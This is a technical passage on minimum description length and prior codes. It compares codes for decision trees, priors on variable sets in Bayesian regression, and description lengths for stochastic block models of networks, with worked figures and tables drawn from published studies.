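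MDL's cumulative loss is much smaller if the code doesn't give short codewords to many models close to the truth. Poland and Hutter prove this for coins whose probability of heads is a finite binary fraction, such as 0.101, when each codeword has at least as many bits as the fraction has binary digits. The loss is then at most a constant times L, as for the mixture. A coin that differs from the fair one by 2^-1024 now needs at least 1,024 bits instead of 10, so MDL will almost certainly never choose it. The constant in their proof is huge, but in their simulations the total loss was at most half of L.

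Having few models also helps. With N coins, the loss is at most a constant times N + L, which is useful for testing a few hypotheses against each other. For independent data, penalizing the model's description slightly more, with b just above 1 in the weights 2^(-bL), also gives strong limits on the error at each step. Poland and Hutter suggest that their conditions for a small cumulative loss amount to having "good codes". That seems fair, although checking the conditions requires knowing how the other models are arranged around the true one, which is still unknown.

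The same gap between ln(1/w) and 21/w appears in regression and classification, where the loss is the squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, conclude that MDL users must choose the models and the prior carefully. The mixture still predicts well with an unfavourable list of models, but it takes more computation, often too much to be practical.

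## What happened when decision trees were coded in different ways?

Researchers wrote codes for decision trees for practical use, whereas Poland and Hutter designed their lists of models to cause problems. When researchers found faults in the tree codes, they tried others and recorded what each change did.

In a decision tree, the first question about an object is at the *root*. Each answer leads either to another question, called a *fork*, or to a *leaf*, which names a class. Quinlan and Rivest explained their 1989 code with a table of 14 Saturday mornings, each described by its outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Nine are marked P, meaning suitable for some unspecified activity, and five are marked N. The receiver has the whole table except the column of Ps and Ns.

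One tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly. It tests the outlook first and labels overcast mornings P. For sunny mornings, it then tests humidity (high means N, normal means P). For rainy mornings, it tests wind (windy means N, calm means P).

The code describes a tree from the top down, finishing each branch before starting the next. A fork is a 1 followed by the name of an attribute, and a leaf is a 0 followed by a class. This tree has three forks and five leaves, so the 1s and 0s take 8 bits. Naming the first attribute, outlook, takes 2 bits because there are four to choose from. Naming each of the other two takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, because outlook has already been tested on that path and only three attributes remain. The five classes take 1 bit each, which brings the total to 18.170 bits.

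The sender must also list the exceptions in each leaf. There are none here, but saying so still takes bits. A leaf with three mornings could have no exceptions or one, so it takes one bit to say which. Together, the five leaves need 5.585 bits, which brings the message to 23.75 bits.

Sending the column directly takes only 14 bits, or 14.874 with an enumeration code that starts with the number of Ps. A tree that is a single leaf marked P takes 15.97 bits, including its five exceptions. That is 7.8 bits less than the five-leaf tree, so the odds favor the single leaf by about 220 to 1. A tree that tests only humidity falls between the two, at 18.94 bits. Quinlan and Rivest accepted the conclusion that 14 mornings aren't enough to justify any test.

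### Trees with three branches

Using one bit per node amounts to tossing a fair coin at each node to decide whether it forks. If every fork has two branches, as in the Wallace tree code, each fork produces one further fork on average, and the tree is finite with probability 1. If every fork has three branches, each produces 1.5 further forks on average, and the tree may grow forever.

Let q be the probability that a three-way tree is finite. The root is a leaf with probability 1/2. Otherwise it has three subtrees, all of which must be finite, so

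q = 1/2 + q³/2

The solution below 1 is q = 0.618, so the code gives 0.38 of its probability to infinite trees, which no sender will transmit.

Normalising would shorten every codeword by 0.69 bits, but the codewords for large trees would still be too long. A three-way tree with k forks has 2k + 1 leaves, so about a third of its nodes are forks. A long string in which a third of the symbols are 1s needs only 0.918 bits per symbol. The code uses 1 bit per node, which makes the description of a large tree's structure 8.9% longer than necessary.

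Quinlan and Rivest had noticed that their code was inefficient for such trees, so they applied an enumeration code to the string of 1s and 0s. But most strings with a given number of 1s don't describe trees. A binary tree with five forks has six leaves, and only 42 of the 462 strings with five 1s and six 0s describe such a tree. The enumeration code allows for all 462, which is 11 times as many as needed, so it wastes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. Their formula also leaves out the length of the string, which the receiver would need to know.

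Wallace and Patrick instead changed the probability of a fork. In their 1993 code, a node whose parent has m branches is a fork with probability 1/m. Each fork therefore has one child fork on average, however many branches it has, and infinite trees get zero probability. The receiver knows m because the parent's attribute, which determines its number of branches, comes earlier in the message. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees* gives the resulting lengths as log₂ m bits for a fork and log₂(m/(m-1)) bits for a leaf. With three branches, a fork takes 1.585 bits and a leaf takes 0.585, and with two branches each takes 1 bit, as before.

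The table gives the bits for the structure of a three-way tree, with the root treated as if it had a three-way parent. The repair column omits the length of the string.

| Forks | Nodes | One bit per node | Quinlan and Rivest's repair | Wallace and Patrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.58 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 15.26 | 14.36 |
| 20 | 61 | 61 | 57.5 | 55.7 |

The new code doesn't shorten every tree with mixed branching. In the weather tree, two of the three branches below the outlook question lead to forks, but the code assigns a fork there a probability of only one in three. If the root still takes one bit, the structure takes 8.75 bits instead of 8.

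### How pure a leaf should be

Wallace and Patrick also changed the code for the classes within a leaf. Quinlan and Rivest treated every number of exceptions, from none to half the leaf, as equally probable, so a leaf with 100 objects was as likely to have 37 exceptions as none. But people use decision trees because they hope to find leaves in which nearly every object belongs to one class, and a prior can give such leaves a higher probability.

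The new code sends the classes one at a time. With two classes, the next object belongs to class c with probability

(n_c + α) / (n + 2α)

where n is the number of objects sent so far from that leaf and n_c is the number of them in class c. Setting α = 1 makes every proportion equally likely beforehand, and smaller values favor pure leaves. For a leaf with 100 objects, all in one class, the code takes 6.7 bits with α = 1 and 1.7 bits with α = 0.1.

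This number can determine whether the method produces a tree at all. The table shows the results of using different leaf codes for the 14 mornings, while keeping the original code lengths for forks, leaves and attribute names.

| Code for the classes in a leaf | Single leaf, total bits | Five-leaf tree, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Quinlan and Rivest | 15.97 | 23.75 |
| α = 1 | 15.87 | 22.66 |
| α = 0.5 | 16.42 | 21.23 |
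| α = 0.1 | 18.18 | 19.04 |
| α = 0.05 | 19.08 | 18.63 |

A prior that favors pure leaves strongly enough reverses the result. Anyone who picks α after looking at the table must also state α in the message, which would take more than the half bit saved in the last row.

The last row also shows why the search matters. With α = 0.05, every tree with a single question gives a much longer message than the single leaf. The best of them tests humidity and takes 24.4 bits, while the one that tests the outlook takes 25.2. A program that adds one question at a time, and stops when the message gets longer, would stop at the single leaf. If it carried on, it would start with humidity and couldn't reach the five-leaf tree, which starts with the outlook. To find that tree, the program has to consider later questions before it chooses the first.

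Trying every tree is rarely possible. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of trees of depth four on ten yes-or-no attributes at about 5.6 × 10^13. A code ranks all of them, but the user sees only the best one the search reached.

### How much the new codes save

The new structure code saves only 10 bits for about every 40 three-way forks or 13 four-way forks. The leaf code can easily matter more. Changing α from 1 to 0.1 saves 5 bits on a single pure leaf with 100 objects, so two such leaves save as much as 40 three-way forks, though mixed leaves then take more bits to encode.

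A shorter message doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes on new objects. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees* reports that Wallace and Patrick's tests showed good generalisation and resistance to overfitting. But a test of a complete method can't separate the effect of the structure code from the effects of the leaf code and the search.

### Counting the data twice

Quinlan and Rivest had tried a cruder remedy. They multiplied the number of data bits by a factor c, which they compared to having c copies of the data. The table gives their full results, as percentages of errors on new objects, next to those of C4, one of the best tree programs of the time.

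| Data set | C4 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Discordant | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| LED | 28.1 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Credit | 16.1 | 17.4 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Endgame | 13.6 | 17.9 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Prob-Disj | 14.9 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

With c = 1, the method did worse than C4 on five of the six data sets. With c = 2, it did better on four. The trees grew a great deal, from 15 leaves to 35 on Endgame and from 17 to 45 on Prob-Disj. At c = 8 the Endgame tree had 71 leaves and was slightly less accurate than at c = 2. (The figures for C4 are averages over several trees, while the description-length method grew only one, so small differences mean little.)

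Doubling the data bits would be a mistake if the data were really independent observations and the code expressed somebody's real prior, because it counts every observation twice. The gain from doubling fits Quinlan and Rivest's suspicion that their code for trees was inefficient. Wallace and Patrick responded by repairing the code and keeping the weights equal. This seems the better approach, because a single factor reduces the weight of forks, attribute names and classes in the same proportion, though the waste may all be in one of them. When all the attributes are binary, for instance, Wallace and Patrick's new structure code changes nothing, so any improvement there has to come from elsewhere.

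The factor of 2 stayed in use anyway. RIPPER, a widely used program that learns if-then rules, halves the number of bits for its rules before adding the bits for the exceptions. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, took this from Quinlan's rule learner C4.5rules and explained it as an adjustment for redundant attributes. This explanation has some merit, because if several conditions pick out nearly the same objects, a rule has several nearly equivalent codewords, and counting only one of them understates the rule's prior. But the size of the adjustment looks arbitrary. Naming one of n conditions takes log n bits, and halving that is right only if each condition has about √n near-equivalents, or about ten when there are 100 possible conditions.

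Quinlan reported in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* (1994) that one common way of applying the principle can select theories that predict poorly, and that adding a simple bias helps. In *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (1995), he replaced that ad hoc bias with a new encoding that had similar benefits. In trials on 25 real data sets, the encoding gave C4.5rules a "small but useful improvement" in accuracy.

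*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) describes the codes in C4.5 and RIPPER as heuristics for pruning, and contrasts them with its own method, which uses description length to choose the final set of rules. Halving the code lengths is easier to justify in a pruning heuristic, because any threshold that works will do, but a posterior probability computed from the halved lengths would be meaningless.

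Theory points the other way from Quinlan and Rivest's trial. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, put the weight λ on the model's bits, so c = 2 corresponds to λ = 1/2 and c = 8 to λ = 1/8. They asked how bad the chosen classifier can be with unlimited data, for the worst possible code and source of data, if the code gives a reasonably short codeword to a classifier with error rate e. For λ up to 1, the answer is

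1 - 2^(-H(e)/λ)

where H(e) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is 10%, the limit is 28% for λ = 1, 48% for λ = 1/2 and 93% for λ = 1/8. Their formula for larger weights gives 17% for λ = 2. In the worst case, then, the way to reduce errors is to give the *model's* bits more weight.

The worst case has an endless list of poor classifiers that make mistakes independently, each wrong, say, a quarter of the time. The chance that a given one gets all m training examples right is 0.75^m, so the first to do so is about (4/3)^m places down the list, and naming it takes roughly 0.415m bits. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but listing its exceptions takes 0.469m bits. The poor classifier therefore has the shorter total description and is chosen, however large m becomes. Reducing λ allows even worse classifiers to be chosen.

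Quinlan and Rivest's experience is compatible with this, because it involved a different code and limited data. A tree code that spends too many bits on each fork leads to trees that omit real structure, and halving the weight on those bits restores some of it. A code that gives short codewords to a huge number of useless classifiers has the opposite fault. Choosing the right weight requires knowing which fault the code has, and the theorem covers the worst code, not a typical one. Zhu and Srebro also note that λ = 1 eventually leads to the best classifier if that classifier's mistakes come only from random label noise.

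### The price of a cut point

The tests so far changed several things at once. A cleaner test involves numerical attributes such as age. A fork on such an attribute checks whether the value is below a cut point, which the code must specify.

The cut point in a decision tree can be coded in several ways. In their experiments, Quinlan and Rivest used log n bits to pick one of the n values in the data, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 values. They also suggested allowing only about √n evenly spaced values, which would halve the number of bits. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees* uses shorter codes near the middle of the range, with 1 bit for the median, 3 bits for each quartile and 5 bits for each of the four remaining octiles. For a tree with 50 cut points and n = 1,000, the difference between using log n and log √n bits per cut point is about 250 bits in total.

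Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995), in *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, grew a large tree for each of seven data sets and then pruned it using a description-length criterion. They repeated this with four different code lengths per cut point, measured in *nats* (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and changed nothing else. The table shows the percentage of new objects that the pruned trees misclassified.

| Data set | 1 nat | 2 nats | 4 nats | 6 nats | Rise from 1 nat to 6 |
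|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.8 | 17.4 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| Vehicle | 29.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 33.7 | 4.4 |
| Segment | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Satimage | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 1.4 |
| Australian | 15.3 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes | 24.1 | 25.3 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 0 |
| DNA | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

Going from 1 nat to 6 adds 7.2 bits per cut point. On Letter, where the task is to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet, this raises the error rate by 6.5 percentage points. Letter needs a very large tree (three other pruning methods left between 1,200 and 1,460 nodes), so the small addition at each fork adds up to thousands of bits. The error rate on DNA doesn't change because its attributes are categorical and have no cut points.

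The best setting, 1 nat per cut point, is far too small to specify a cut point properly, since it can only pick out one of about 2.7 equally probable ones. It probably works because it partly makes up for the low weight that the other half of the message, which encodes the data, gives to accuracy. Instead of using the ordinary code for the classes, Mehta and colleagues counted mistakes and added the model's length in nats, so each mistake adds 1 nat. As a code for 26 letters, this corresponds to expecting the tree's prediction to be right only about 10% of the time.

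A two-way fork must remove more mistakes than the number of nats assigned to its cut point plus about 1.4 for the extra nodes. At 1 nat it must remove at least three mistakes, and at 6 nats at least eight, a threshold that rules out many small but real distinctions between letters. Mehta and colleagues chose 1 nat by looking at the same test results that they later compared with other methods, though they used one value for all seven data sets and saw the same pattern on many others.

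### Later codes

Recent tree learners still use different codes for the tree's structure. In *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) predict a whole distribution for a numerical quantity, with a histogram in each leaf. They encode the number of leaves K with Rissanen's log-star code, then the tree's index in a list of all binary trees with K leaves. They mention that the tree could instead be treated as a random branching process, as a one-bit-per-node code does, but they prefer to put an explicit prior on size.

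For binary trees, the two codes describe the structure in nearly the same number of bits. The structure of a tree with 6 leaves takes 11.3 bits under Yang and van Leeuwen's code and 11 bits under the code that uses one bit per node. With 50 leaves, it takes 100.1 and 99 bits, respectively.

An error in a constant could matter more. Yang and van Leeuwen's formula for log-star adds 2.865 bits, where Rissanen's adds log₂ 2.865, or about 1.52 bits. They use log-star to encode the number of leaves, the precision of every cut point and the number of bars in every histogram. If their program follows the printed formula, each extra leaf adds about 2.7 bits too many, because it brings another cut point and another histogram. This divides the larger tree's prior odds by about 6.5. They report that their trees are smaller than those of other tree methods and more accurate than other interpretable methods,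 but they didn't test how much of this depends on the code.

Averaging over many trees is another way to make the choice of code matter less. In *Learning Classification Trees*, Buntine (1991) compared Bayesian tree averaging with the tree programs C4 and CART and with a reimplemented description-length method. The full Bayesian method was consistently at least as accurate as the others. More recently, Mahfoud and colleagues trained a neural network to sample trees from the posterior. Their prior is based on a code length in which each fork adds log 4, plus the length needed to encode its attribute and cut point. The log 4 is equivalent to the earlier one bit per node, since each extra two-way fork also adds one leaf. Their predictions improved as they averaged more trees, but they also used only one code, so we can't tell from their experiment how much averaging protects against a bad one.

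## Which code for sets of variables works best in regression?

Statisticians have compared priors on models more systematically in regression than in any other field. They have compared three kinds of code for the 2^p subsets of p candidate variables.

The flat code uses p bits for every set, which gives all sets equal weight, while the simplest enumeration code gives equal weight to every set *size*. Statisticians call the enumeration code's prior *beta-binomial(1,1)*, after the beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every probability of including a variable as equally likely. A beta-binomial(1,b) prior with b above 1 favors small inclusion probabilities, and therefore small sets.

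Under a *complexity prior*, each variable takes some multiple of log p bits. *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty* (Porwal and Raftery, 2022) uses a version in which a set of k variables takes κk log p bits, plus a constant that normalises the weights. Setting κ = 1 gives Wei and colleagues' list code, and κ = 2 adds another log p bits per variable. The table gives the code lengths for 100 candidates.

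| Variables in the set | Equal weight per set | Equal weight per size | Complexity, κ = 1 | Complexity, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.6 | 67.9 | 132.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 103.0 | 333.6 | 664.4 |

If each model size gets equal weight, the first variable adds 6.6 bits to the code length and the tenth adds only 3.2. The complexity priors add the same amount for every variable, either 6.6 or 13.3 bits depending on the prior.

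### Adding useless candidates

To compare two sets, a Bayesian averages the probability of the data over each set's coefficients, weighted by a prior. This average is the set's *marginal likelihood*, and the ratio of two marginal likelihoods is a *Bayes factor*. The averaging already penalises size. A larger set spreads its probability over more possible data, so adding a useless variable usually lowers the marginal likelihood.

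Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem*, explain why this penalty does not prevent false discoveries from accumulating when the list of candidate variables is long. Adding a thousand other variables to the list does not change the Bayes factor between two particular sets. If each useless variable has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, 20 of them produce one false discovery on average, and 1,000 produce 50. Only the prior on sets can correct for this, by lowering each variable's prior probability of inclusion as the list grows.

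Equal weight for every set doesn't do that, because each variable's chance of inclusion is 1/2 however many others there are. Under equal weight for every size, the prior odds of the empty set against a particular one-variable set are 30 to 1 with 30 candidates and 60 to 1 with 60. The odds of a set of nine against a set of ten are 2.1 to 1 with 30 candidates and 5.1 to 1 with 60. (Scott and Berger's text gives "about four-to-one" for the last figure, but their formula gives 5.1.)

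Scott and Berger simulated data in which ten variables had real effects of various strengths, and then added useless variables to the list. They counted a useless variable as a false positive if its posterior probability of inclusion was at least 1/2. The last two columns of the table are for one real variable, with a coefficient of 0.41.

| Useless variables | False positives, equal weight per set | False positives, equal weight per size | Probability of the real variable, per set | Probability of the real variable, per size |
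|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

With 90 useless variables, equal weight per set selects seven of the real variables and ten useless ones. Equal weight per size corrects this and selects no useless variables, but it misses weaker effects and selects only four of the real ones.

The difference can be even larger with real data. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) describes a study of 4,088 genes. Equal weight per size gave one gene a posterior probability of 0.97 and gave 97% of the genes less than 0.005. Equal weight per set left most genes near their prior probability of 0.5.

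Another way to correct for the length of the list is to estimate the chance of inclusion from the data and treat the estimate as if it had been known in advance. Scott and Berger show that this can fail badly. If the empty set has the highest marginal likelihood, even by a tiny margin, the estimated chance is exactly zero and the empty set gets a posterior probability of 1. Likewise, the full set gets a posterior probability of 1 if its marginal likelihood is slightly higher than the rest. In coding terms, the sender chose the code after seeing the data but didn't include that choice in the message.

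### The full set's short codeword

Giving each size of set the same total prior weight makes the full set's codeword as short as the empty set's. Berger and colleagues found that this can determine the result. In a study of childhood obesity with 47 candidate variables and 591 observations, the full set had the highest posterior probability, which they considered scientifically implausible.

The full set takes log 48 = 5.6 bits under this code and a particular set of 12 variables takes 41.2 bits, so the prior odds are 52 billion to 1 in favor of the full set. Making the weight of size k proportional to 1/(k + 1) only reduces the odds to about 14 billion to 1, and the full set was still the most probable. Under the other six priors that Berger and colleagues tried, the most probable set had between 8 and 15 variables.

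The variables' individual probabilities, which average over all sets, changed much less. Under equal weight per size, 16 variables had a posterior probability above 1/2, and under six of the other seven priors, between 14 and 16 did. As with the predictions that Poland and Hutter studied, averaging protects much better against an awkward code than picking the single best model does.

One remedy is to limit a variable's chance of inclusion to about 1/2, so that no set has more prior weight than a smaller one. But any prior with that property must give the full set a long codeword. With 47 variables, there are 1.6 × 10^13 sets of 23, and if the full set has no more weight than any of them, its codeword needs at least 43.9 bits. Berger and colleagues accept that some people will find this too severe.

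### What the theorems require

In theory, priors that fall faster with size work better. Castillo and van der Vaart (2012), in *Needles and Straw in a Haystack*, studied a simple case with n measurements. Each is an unknown mean plus noise of variance 1, and only s of the means differ from zero. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the true and estimated means.

If s of n means are non-zero, someone who knew which ones could achieve an error of about s. Without that knowledge, no method can guarantee an error much below 2s ln(n/s) when s is a small fraction of n. For 25 non-zero means among 500, these errors are about 25 and 150. Naming s items out of n also takes roughly s log(n/s) bits.

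Castillo and van der Vaart prove that the posterior concentrates on estimates whose error is at most a constant times s log(n/s), provided that the prior meets certain conditions. The main one is *exponential decrease*. If π(s) is the total prior weight of all sets of size s, then

π(s) ≤ D × π(s - 1)

for some D below 1, at least for sizes above a fixed multiple of the true one. In bits, the codeword for the size must grow by at least log(1/D) with each variable, on top of the bits that name the variables.

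The weights also mustn't fall too fast, or the true size will get too little weight. The prior on the non-zero means needs tails at least as heavy as those of the Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero. A normal distribution has lighter tails, so it pulls estimates of large means too far towards zero.

Exponential decrease is a mild requirement. The beta-binomial(1, n + 1) prior satisfies it with D = 1/2, which adds only one bit per variable. Equal weight for every size has D = 1 and narrowly fails it, though the theorem doesn't imply that priors outside its conditions perform badly. In simulations with 500 measurements, Castillo and van der Vaart tried two families of priors, each with a strong and a weak penalty. The weak penalty did fairly well throughout, and in one of the families it amounts to about 0.1 bits per variable.

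For regression in general, *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* requires π(s) to fall faster. Each added variable must divide π(s) by at least a constant times a positive power of p, and by at most a constant times a higher power. The code for the size must therefore grow by a multiple of log p bits per variable. The squared prediction error is then at most of order s log p, if the noise variance is known and the candidates aren't too strongly correlated. If the code for the size grows by more than log p per variable, the total posterior probability of the sets that contain the true set plus useless variables tends to zero, under somewhat stricter conditions.

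### Fourteen data sets

Porwal and Raftery tested eight priors on sets of variables. Three were beta-binomial: one gave each size equal weight, one had an expected size of seven, and one was tuned to the data. Three others gave every variable the same fixed chance of inclusion, either 1/2, 7/p or an estimate from the data. The last two were the complexity priors with κ = 1 and κ = 2. Porwal and Raftery combined each of the eight with three priors on the coefficients, making 24 methods.

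The simulations used 14 real data sets, ranging from 14 candidate variables and 777 observations to 3,116 candidates and 64 observations. Four had more candidates than observations. The realistic "true" equation for each data set was the largest one in which every variable was statistically significant at the 5% level. If there were more than 30 candidates, they were first screened down to 30 or fewer. The simulations then kept the real values of the candidate variables and generated 100 new sets of outcomes from that equation.

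The simulations measured the error in the estimated coefficients, the quality of the intervals around them, and how well the posterior probabilities separated true variables from useless ones. To test prediction, Porwal and Raftery split each data set 100 times, each time fitting the methods to three quarters of the data and scoring their point predictions and intervals on the rest. They divided every score by a reference method's score and averaged the results over the data sets.

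Equal weight per size had the best average score with each of the three coefficient priors. The top three of the 24 methods were the three beta-binomial priors, all with the same coefficient prior. Equal weight per set did worse, and the complexity priors came last. The rankings were similar across the five measures, with a correlation of 0.77 between the scores for estimating coefficients and for predicting outcomes.

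The comparison may slightly favour equal weight per size, because Porwal and Raftery picked the three coefficient priors in an earlier study of 21 methods, *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty*, where they had paired all of them with equal weight per size. But this can hardly explain why the complexity priors did worse than equal weight per set, which didn't have that advantage either.

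### Why theory and simulation can both be right

The theorems give the worst-case growth rate of the error only up to a constant factor, so a prior can have the best possible rate and a poor constant. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* (Castillo, 2024) gives the example of a prior under which each of n means has a 1/n chance of being non-zero. The prior's rate is nearly optimal, but in practice the prior is often too conservative, because it tends to set effects below √(2 ln n) times the noise to zero. For n = 500, this threshold is 3.5 times the noise. The complexity prior with κ = 1 is almost the same, since it gives each variable a 1/(p + 1) chance of being included.

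We can work out the size of the effect for one of Porwal and Raftery's data sets, which covers Boston house prices and has 506 observations and 103 candidate variables. With their best coefficient prior, the marginal likelihood penalises each extra coefficient by about 2.3 bits. If the noise variance is known and the variables are uncorrelated, adding a variable whose estimated coefficient is t standard errors from zero shortens the code for the data by about 0.69t² bits. Adding the variable raises the posterior probability of the set only if this reduction exceeds the 2.3 bits plus the increase in the set's code length.

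| Prior on sets | Standard errors needed | Useless variables per 100 that pass by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per set | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Equal weight per size, 20th variable | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Equal weight per size, 10th variable | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Equal weight per size, 1st variable | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Complexity, κ = 1 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Complexity, κ = 2 | 4.8 | 0.0002 |

Porwal and Raftery's true equations could contain any variable whose coefficient was more than about two standard errors from zero. The complexity priors would usually leave out those with coefficients between two and three and a half standard errors from zero. Raising κ from 1 to 2 leaves out still more of the true variables and prevents almost no further false inclusions, because there are already hardly any at κ = 1.

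Equal weight per size does well because its threshold for adding variables adapts: it is as strict about the first variable as the complexity prior with κ = 1, then relaxes as more variables prove useful. This flexibility helps little when the truth is a handful of strong effects among thousands of candidates, and the theorems mostly concern such cases. Porwal and Raftery cite work by Rossell and colleagues showing that complexity priors can do poorly in finite samples when the truth isn't sparse.

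The theorems cover any fixed set of true coefficients that meets their conditions, and only the statistician's prior uses the Laplace distribution. Porwal and Raftery therefore also misread the theorems when they suggest that these assume data drawn from a prior with Laplace-distributed coefficients. They are right that the theorems assume the noise variance is known.

### Looking for the true set

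A different measure can reverse the ranking. *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* (2026) measures how much posterior probability falls on exactly the true set of variables. In its simulations, a prior with equal weight on each size failed to concentrate the posterior on that set. The steeper beta-binomial(1,p) prior did better but also failed. Only two priors succeeded, and both give size k a weight roughly proportional to 1/k!.

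The reason lies in the sets that contain all the true variables and one useless one. If the true set has k variables, there are p - k such sets, and their total prior weight relative to the true set is

(k + 1) × π(k + 1) / π(k)

For a true set of ten variables, this ratio is 11 under equal weight per size, about 5.5 under beta-binomial(1,p) when p is large, and 1 when the weights are proportional to 1/k!. Under the beta-binomial priors the ratio grows with k, so the problem gets worse when larger data sets come with larger true sets.

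With many candidate variables, the complexity prior with κ = 1 also gives size k a weight proportional to 1/k!. So practically the same prior was among the worst in Porwal and Raftery's comparison but among the best at identifying the true set. Including a useless variable with a small coefficient does little harm to predictions, but it makes the selected set wrong.

Ghosh (2025), in *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control*, compared priors for yes-or-no outcomes when the data arrive in a stream, and found that none was best in every scenario. The "matryoshka doll" prior, which succeeded in the 2026 simulations, here fell between beta-binomial priors that favor small sets more strongly and those that favor them less strongly.

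Practice also varies. *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (2025), a study of reading and mathematics targets, cites Porwal and Raftery's result and compares several priors by predictive performance, but then gives every set of variables equal prior weight.

Berger and colleagues looked for one prior to recommend generally but report that they couldn't find one. They advise against equal weight per set and against equal weight per size, the latter because it gives the full set a short codeword. Their choice among the remaining priors depends partly on where the candidate variables came from. Adding a variable should make the existing ones less probable if people have been adding "junk" variables, but not if every variable on the list is there for a good scientific reason. When the number of candidates grows from 20 to 200, a variable's prior chance of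 inclusion falls from 0.24 to 0.17 if the total weight on sets of size k is proportional to 1/(k + 1), but stays at 1/3 under a beta-binomial(1,2) prior.

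## How do codes for networks and formulas change what is found?

In regression, changing the code mostly moved weak variables into or out of the selected set. When the models are groupings of a network's nodes, a new code can triple the number of groups, and when they are formulas for a curve, it can change which formula ranks first.

### Groups in a network

A network consists of nodes, such as people, and links between pairs of them. A *stochastic block model* divides the nodes into groups and assumes that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. Members of a group have similar patterns of links but needn't be linked to each other. For example, in a network that links actors to the films they appeared in, actors can form groups even though no two actors are linked.

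Peixoto (2012), in *Parsimonious module inference in large networks*, described a network of N nodes and E links with a message in three parts. The first part names each node's group. There are B^N ways to assign N nodes to B groups, so this takes N log B bits. The second part is a table of the number of links within each group and between each pair of groups. The table has B(B+1)/2 entries that add up to E, and the number of such tables is

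C(B(B+1)/2 + E - 1, E)

These two parts specify a model in which every network that fits the grouping and the table is equally probable. The third part identifies the actual network, and its length is the logarithm of the number of networks that fit.

*A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) describes one of Peixoto's artificial networks, which has 64 separate cliques. Each clique has ten nodes, and every two nodes in it are linked. Fitting the model gave 32 groups of two cliques each. The table gives the lengths in bits under the 2012 code.

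| Part of the message | 32 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each node's group | 3,200 | 3,840 |
| Table of link counts | 2,112 | 4,859 |
| Network, formula for sparse groups | 7,473 | 4,593 |
| Total | 12,785 | 13,292 |
| Network, exact count | 5,936 | 0 |
| Total with the exact count | 11,248 | 8,699 |

With the formula for sparse groups, separating the cliques saves one bit for each of the 2,880 links but adds 2,747 bits to the table of link counts and 640 to the grouping, so merging them into 32 groups gives a shorter message. Peixoto warned that this formula overstates the length for dense groups. An exact count favors 64 separate groups, because only one network fits once the receiver knows that each group of ten nodes has 45 links. The number of groups found here therefore depends on an approximation in the code for the *data*.

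### The square-root limit

Exact counting doesn't help in sparse networks. Even if no links run between groups, using B groups instead of one saves only log B bits per link, while naming the groups takes log B bits per node. Grouping therefore saves at most (E - N) log B bits, minus the length of the table. If a network has fewer links than nodes, the shortest message always puts all its nodes in one group.

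Doubling the number of groups increases this maximum saving by E - N bits, however many groups there are already. But it roughly quadruples the number of entries in the table, which takes about ½B² log E bits according to *Local network growth* (2026). (This approximation holds while the table has far fewer entries than the network has links.) Beyond some number of groups, the table must grow by more than the extra groups save. Peixoto showed that this number is a constant times √E, so for a fixed average number of links per node it grows as √N. The constant is about 0.54 for an average of five links and 0.70 for ten. (Peixoto's printed equation for the constant has 1/k where the description length leads to 2/k, with k the average number of links.)

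The limit arises because the code treats every table as equally probable. A more detailed table makes the limit stricter. For example, if the table listed link counts for every *triple* of groups, the limit would grow only as the cube root of E.

With the flat code, whether a small group is found also depends on distant parts of the network. Suppose a network has 100 groups and a million links. Splitting one group in two adds about 770 bits to the table, so two clusters with no links between them will stay merged if they have fewer than 770 links in total. In a smaller network, the same two clusters might well be separate groups.

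### Describing the table with another block model

In *Hierarchical block structures and high-resolution model selection in large networks*, Peixoto (2013) noted that the table of link counts is itself a network whose nodes are the groups. A second block model can describe this network by sorting the groups into larger groups. A third can describe the second model's table, and so on until a single group remains. The flat code is the special case with one level.

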